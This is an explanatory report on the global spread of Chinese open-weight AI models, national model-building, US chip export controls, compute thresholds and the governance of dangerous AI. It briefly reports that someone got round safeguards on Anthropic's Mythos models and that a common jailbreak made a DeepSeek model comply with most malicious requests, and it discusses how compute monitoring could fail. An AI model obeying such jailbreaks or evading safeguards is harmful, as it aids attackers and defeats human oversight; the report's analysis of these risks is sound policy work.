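Developers who adapt an existing model increasingly choose a Chinese one. In August 2025, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Late that year, seven of the ten most downloaded models were Chinese. Developers had also uploaded more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, more than for any Western model family. Luong attributes this partly to permissive licences and partly to the steady supply of new models. The number of Chinese open models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025.

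Download and derivative counts are a poor guide to how many people use the models. Automated systems can download the same model thousands of times, and Hugging Face counts a compressed copy as a derivative even if nobody has trained it further. The most downloaded model in late 2025 was a small ByteDance model that writes descriptions of videos, so downloads don't seem to reflect which models people chat with most.

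Some national projects also build on Chinese models. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen in 2025, after using models from Google and Meta. In the United Arab Emirates, a university and the technology company G42 based their reasoning model K2 Think on Qwen. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million.

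Whether the result counts as a national model is partly a political question. In January 2026 South Korea dropped the internet company Naver from a government competition to build a "sovereign" model, because Naver had used a component from Qwen to process images.

American companies have adopted Chinese models too. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published an investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One model helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

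Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything. They benefit from Alibaba's training but pay only to run the model, so Alibaba earns nothing from them to spend on the next one. Because companies can use Chinese models without paying the developers, nobody can measure this use from sales figures. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that the models are already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track. A venture capitalist's rough estimate that 80% of US start-ups build on Chinese models is therefore almost impossible to check.

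### Training a model

Training is much more concentrated. The United States and China control about 90% of the compute for developing and running frontier models, and the 50 highest-ranked models all come from those two countries, according to a CNAS index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

Other countries have still trained large models from scratch. The table compares three of these models with Chinese and American ones. The figures for Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 come from Luong, and the rest are estimates from the formula 6*ND*.

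| Model | Country | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | United Arab Emirates | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| K-EXAONE (2026) | South Korea | 23 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | China | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
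| Qwen3-Max (2025) | China | Not published | 36 trillion | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Grok 4 (2025) | United States | Not published | Not published | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

Switzerland's Apertus took nearly twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, yet V3 is a much stronger model. Apertus is a dense model, while V3 is a mixture of experts. Apertus's developers, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, also had aims besides performance. They covered more than 1,000 languages, left out websites that had opted out of AI training, and published their data and methods. Still, the comparison suggests that a small, rich country can already find enough compute for a model like V3 but lacks the methods, data and experienced staff to build one.

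K-EXAONE, a mixture-of-experts model from the Korean company LG, took less than half as much compute to train as V3. It is some of the best evidence that efficient designs help countries outside the United States and China train their own models. But efficient designs do not put these countries at the frontier. Grok 4 took more than 300 times as much compute as K-EXAONE, and by autumn 2026 the best open-weight models from these countries were well behind China's.

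India has concentrated on its own languages. Sarvam, a start-up with government support, trains models that Indian health and education services use. It adapted its first large model from one made by France's Mistral, but in February 2026 it introduced models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch.

Older capabilities are getting cheaper to reproduce. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that in 2026 a developer could match a 2023 model for less than $10 million, even if the original training run cost tens of millions, so a determined government "can always build last year's model". But the most advanced models are getting harder to match. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion by their estimate, and needs about as much electricity as a small city. The European Union plans several centres of this size, while the American company SpaceXAI already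 has about 550,000 chips at a single site.

Even the countries that spend the most rely on foreign suppliers. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but it uses American chips and had to accept limits on its cooperation with China to get them. About 70% of the national AI projects in the CNAS index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

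### Losing access

Customers of an AI service can suddenly lose access to it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The department reportedly did this because someone had found a way round the safeguards that stopped the models from helping hackers. Anthropic could not quickly work out which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone.

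Companies that used the models through large cloud providers lost access at the same time, so buying through an intermediary did not protect them. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, with stronger safeguards. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, legal commentators considered the restrictions the first use of export controls to limit access to a running model rather than to chips or weights. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

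The US government had already tried to control model weights through the AI Diffusion Rule, which it later abandoned. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The 2018 export-control law behind the rule remained in force, and the Commerce Department relied on it in June 2026.

Some Chinese developers also withhold models. Alibaba, whose models are the base for more than 100,000 derivatives, keeps its best ones for paying customers. Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese training run of 2025 in Luong's comparison, is closed, and so is its successor, Qwen 3.6 Max.

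Prices have risen as well. In January 2026 Moonshot's K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, on a mix of three input tokens to one output token. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, cost $4.81. Six months later Moonshot's best model was K3, whose launch price works out to $6 on the same mix, five times as much as K2.5's. K3 is a much better model, and people can still use older ones cheaply. The House Homeland Security Committee describes this stage of China's strategy as a "monetization phase".

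A shortage of chips gives a company reasons both to publish its models and to keep them closed. If Moonshot publishes the weights of K3, customers can run the model on their own chips, which helps when Moonshot doesn't have enough chips to serve them all. But those customers may pay Moonshot nothing, and it needs income to rent or buy more chips. DeepSeek could release its models openly because a hedge fund financed it. Companies that depend on outside investors may find that harder, so the open releases of 2025 do not reliably show what Chinese laboratories will do next.

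Closing future models does not affect copies that people already have, though these will gradually fall behind the frontier.

Other governments could also restrict the use of open-weight models. In July 2026, after reports that the United States might limit access to Chinese ones, 179 founders and companies wrote to the government to defend them. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement arguing that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, did not sign it. By September, Congress was considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

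### Independence or a new supplier?

Supporters of open weights argue that open weights make AI more democratic, because people can use, study and change a model without anyone's permission. This argument grew stronger in June 2026, when companies that relied on Fable lost access to it for more than two weeks, while no government could have switched off the Qwen models on Airbnb's servers. Open weights also let people serve markets that large companies neglect. Alibaba has no strong commercial reason to perfect its models in Lao, but a university in Laos can try to improve Qwen's Lao itself.

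Critics reply that users are only exchanging one supplier for another. CNAS (2026) argues that China's open-weight releases and low prices create structural dependence, which gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage and spreads the party's ideology, along with security flaws, into foreign systems. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the House chairmen's findings under the title "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". The chairmen compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and the government later paid billions to remove.

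The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A telephone network needs spare parts and updates from its manufacturer for years, whereas a downloaded model keeps working without its developer. Companies can also replace a model more easily than thousands of radio masts, though this can still take substantial work. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model it had built into a larger system.

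Security is a stronger objection. The US standards institute NIST found DeepSeek's models easier to attack than comparable American ones, and Chinese models may avoid topics that Beijing censors. Users can test for such problems and retrain the model, but they can't be sure of finding a deliberately hidden flaw. Running the model on their own servers keeps their data from going straight to China but doesn't remove the model's flaws.

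Open weights do much less to free users from relying on others for future models and hardware. A government that replaces ChatGPT with its own copy of K3 no longer needs OpenAI's permission to use AI, but it needs Moonshot to publish a successor and will probably run the model on American chips. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of open models, and the machines and staff to run them, rather than assume they can download the next one.

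## What follows for export controls and for limits on dangerous AI?

The US government has to decide how tightly to restrict chips without knowing what Chinese developers would have built with more of them. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, treats the dispute as one about timelines and predictions. Critics of the controls predict that a shortage of chips will speed up Chinese chipmaking and the development of efficient methods, while supporters predict that it will hurt Chinese developers more each year because running experiments, serving customers and operating AI agents will all take more compute.

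### The argument that controls backfire

Brookings pointed out in January 2025 that Chinese companies could already buy restricted chips on the black market or use chips in other countries, while American chipmakers lost sales. It also predicted that scarcity would leave China with both efficient methods and leading chips of its own. It advised the United States to outpace China through domestic investment and "an innovation-friendly AI regulatory climate".

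According to Rhodium Group, Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects tighter export controls to make China self-reliant sooner and thinks selling chips would keep it dependent on American technology.

Rhodium's projections for 2030 help test this. The table shows the projected ratio of US compute to that of Chinese companies.

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
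|---|---|---|
| Looser: Chinese companies rent chips abroad through large American cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
| Strict: enforcement against smuggling and foreign rentals, no H200 licences | 17 | 5 |

In either column, strict controls leave the US further ahead. The critics' argument requires something close to a scenario in which strict controls push China to expand its chip factories quickly and looser ones do not. The US would then have five times as much compute as China in 2030 under either policy, and strict controls would have cost it years of chip sales without increasing its lead.

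Even then, strict controls would give the US a larger lead in the meantime, with 12 times as much compute in 2027 instead of 7 times. How much that matters depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If it soon gives the leader a decisive advantage, the lead in 2027 matters more than the lead in 2030. If its effects come gradually, the US has less reason to give up sales for a temporary lead.

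So far, the evidence on Chinese chipmaking favours supporters of controls. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that in 2026 the US will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Huawei the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000. Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls, so it already wanted self-reliance, though the controls may have made it try harder. Because Beijing limits imports of Nvidia's chips, Washington may not be able to keep China dependent by offering to sell more.

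### The argument that the gap will matter more

CNAS (2025) expects a lead in compute to reinforce itself, because a country with more chips can run more of the experiments that lead to efficient methods. AI agents could strengthen this effect. In the earlier example, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute still did 18% to 43% as much research, because it had as many researchers. If agents did all the research, the laboratory would also have only a tenth as many researchers, so it would do a tenth as much research, however easily compute and labour can replace each other.

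Lennart Heim argues in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that the best model is the wrong thing to compare. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with far fewer chips can still gather enough for one flagship. It cannot support as many laboratories, try as many approaches or serve as many customers. Heim compares AI systems to remote employees and says that a country with ten times the compute can employ ten times as many. (His own chart, with 77% of compute in the US and 12% in China, implies about six times.)

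Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but on Epoch AI's index they were still months behind at the end of the year. His main argument doesn't depend on that forecast, but it does depend on American compute mostly benefiting American AI. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that these data centres also help Chinese models spread. A lead in compute lets a country run more AI, but its companies may choose to run foreign models. Airbnb, for example, runs Qwen on servers in the United States.

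### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic, which has a stake in the outcome, makes the boldest forecast. Its *2028* (2026) predicts that American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028 if the US and its allies block smuggling and foreign rentals, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and curb distillation. Anthropic rejects the argument that efficiency can make up for a shortage of compute, saying that better methods multiply the value of compute but do not replace it.

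Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends, because it sells closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones. Nvidia would profit from the opposite policies. Brookings lists Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft as donors, though it says they did not influence its commentary.

The earlier formula for a follower's delay, ln(*r*)/ln(*g*), gives a rough check of Anthropic's forecast if *r* is the leader's advantage in compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the US about 11 times as much compute as China. That implies a delay of 26 months if methods improve threefold a year and 12 months if tenfold, so the forecast is plausible.

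But the same formula gives 11 to 23 months for the ratio of 8.1 that Pilz and Khan estimated for 2026, and most measurements that year put the actual delay at five to eight months. Anthropic blames smuggled and rented chips as well as distillation. The ratio already includes rented chips, so they can't explain the difference. Distillation could explain it, and so could more efficient Chinese methods, or a decision to concentrate scarce chips on a few models, as Heim describes. If distillation is the main reason, a successful crackdown could produce the lead Anthropic expects. If the main reason is that Chinese engineers are good at saving compute, a crackdown would lengthen the delay much less.

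Pilz and Khan also argue for tighter controls. By their figures, a ban on foreign rentals could raise the American advantage in compute from 8.1-fold to about 12-fold if it cut off the third of Chinese compute that is abroad. Chip sales matter even more for new supply. The Institute for Progress estimated that the US would acquire 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. If it let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a weaker relative of the B300, the US would acquire less than four times as much.

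### What to look for in 2027

In November 2026, *America and China*, an article in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, put the American lead at six to nine months and the compute advantage at about seven to one. Against that baseline, the loss of rented chips from February 2027 will be the clearest test of the two forecasts.

| What to observe | Would favour supporters of controls | Would favour critics |
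|---|---|---|
| Delay of the best Chinese models | Grows to more than a year | Stays the same or shrinks |
| Huawei's output of computing power compared with Nvidia's | Falls to about 2%, as the Council on Foreign Relations forecast | Rises well above the 4% forecast for 2026 |
| Compute that Chinese methods need for a given result | Falls no faster than in the US | Falls faster, especially at laboratories that lost chips |
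| Chinese AI services | More rationing and higher prices | Lower prices and fewer limits |

The delay alone could be misleading. If smuggled chips replace the rented ones, Chinese laboratories may keep up without facing a worse shortage, and neither forecast will have been fairly tested. Black-market prices could help show whether this is happening. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the American price. If that markup rises and the delay stays short, critics will have good evidence that Chinese developers can cope with scarcity. If the markup collapses, that would suggest chips are getting through.

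Anthropic's forecast is for 2028, and new chip factories take years to build, so one year's results can't settle the dispute.

### Why a fixed threshold covers less each year

Efficient methods also make it harder for governments to limit dangerous AI. One simple rule requires developers to get permission to train or release a model if its training compute exceeds a threshold. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule set such a threshold for exports at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Regulators like these thresholds because a developer can calculate the compute before training, before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

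Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability, such as designing a biological weapon, takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. The table shows how that requirement falls, and how many H800s would be needed to meet it in 90 days at the average speed DeepSeek achieved with V3.

| Years from now | FLOP needed with threefold yearly gains | H800s | FLOP needed with tenfold yearly gains | H800s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
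| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 38,000 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 38,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 13,000 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,800 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4,200 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 380 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,400 | 10<sup>23</sup> | 38 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 160 | 10<sup>21</sup> | 1 |

Within a year, developers could train such a model without reaching the threshold. Princeton's cluster of 300 chips would be large enough after about four and a half years if efficiency triples each year, or a little over two years if it rises tenfold each year. The November rule on remote access has the same weakness, since the roughly 760 H100s at its limit would be enough after three and a half years at the slower rate or less than two at the faster one.

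A government could keep lowering the threshold, but regulators would then spend more and more of their time on harmless models. If efficiency tripled every year, the threshold would have to fall to 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after three years, low enough to cover Apertus, a 2025 model from Swiss universities.

A fixed compute threshold still covers the leading developers, whose training runs keep growing, but it misses the developers who follow them. Pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which roughly matched GPT-5 in CAISI's tests, took only about a tenth of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

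### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still stop the development of dangerous AI if they agreed to do so later. He works at MIRI, the institute that produced the 60-fold estimate of yearly progress. He considers a system in which countries ban training above a threshold, move all large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips and inspect one another.

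Better algorithms weaken this system by letting developers train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, and eventually on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably be unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so the system would also restrict research that makes AI more capable for the same compute. It would probably ban work such as DeepSeek's papers on efficient training.

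Controlling a finished model is harder than preventing its training. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models fill only about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

Barnett says there is no clear point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do. He therefore advises governments to act early by tracking chips, building location checks into new ones and keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few places. One objection is that such uncertainty could justify restrictions at any time. Barnett answers that his measures cost relatively little now and would not themselves halt AI development.

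### The time to prepare

Pilz and colleagues are more hopeful about what governments can do as capabilities spread. The developers with the most compute usually reach a new capability first, so governments can begin by overseeing a handful of companies. Those companies can test for dangerous capabilities, warn the government and help build defences before others catch up. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need about four years to reach the same capability if efficiency tripled each year, and two years if it rose tenfold each year.

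A developer that publishes its weights can cut that time to days. Moonshot posted Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable, which would give defenders more time.

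Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks, is an example of how defenders can use a head start. Anthropic says the makers of Firefox had early access and used the model to fix more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. K3 came out three months later and failed the hardest part of the government tests on Chrome, so defenders had at least a few months' head start on anyone relying on open weights. But a head start helps many hospitals and factories less, because they run old software that they rarely update, while browser makers can send a fix to most users within days.

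In some fields, a head start may help very little. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers, so even a better model might not protect people against attackers using a weaker one. They advise governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread of such capabilities.

### Wide access as a benefit and a risk

Some people want AI to spread and others fear that it will, often with the same models in mind. Open weights make users more independent and help defenders whom developers do not choose for early access to closed models. Restricting access would also be dangerous, because it would concentrate power in a few companies and the governments that regulate them.

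However, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Some models are released with weak safeguards. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. If a future model could help someone start an epidemic, the benefits of open weights would not outweigh that risk.

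For today's models, the two aims are mostly compatible. Barnett would let people keep using existing models because he doesn't think they are catastrophically dangerous. Even the House chairmen who warn against Chinese open-weight models want to build an American alternative, so they object more to the supplier than to wide access.

The conflict is sharper over hardware. Barnett recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, so that most chips stay in large data centres that governments can monitor. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to own the computers that run their most important AI systems. A small country that followed Barnett's advice would make dangerous training easier to detect, but a foreign government could cut off its access, as the US government did to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026.
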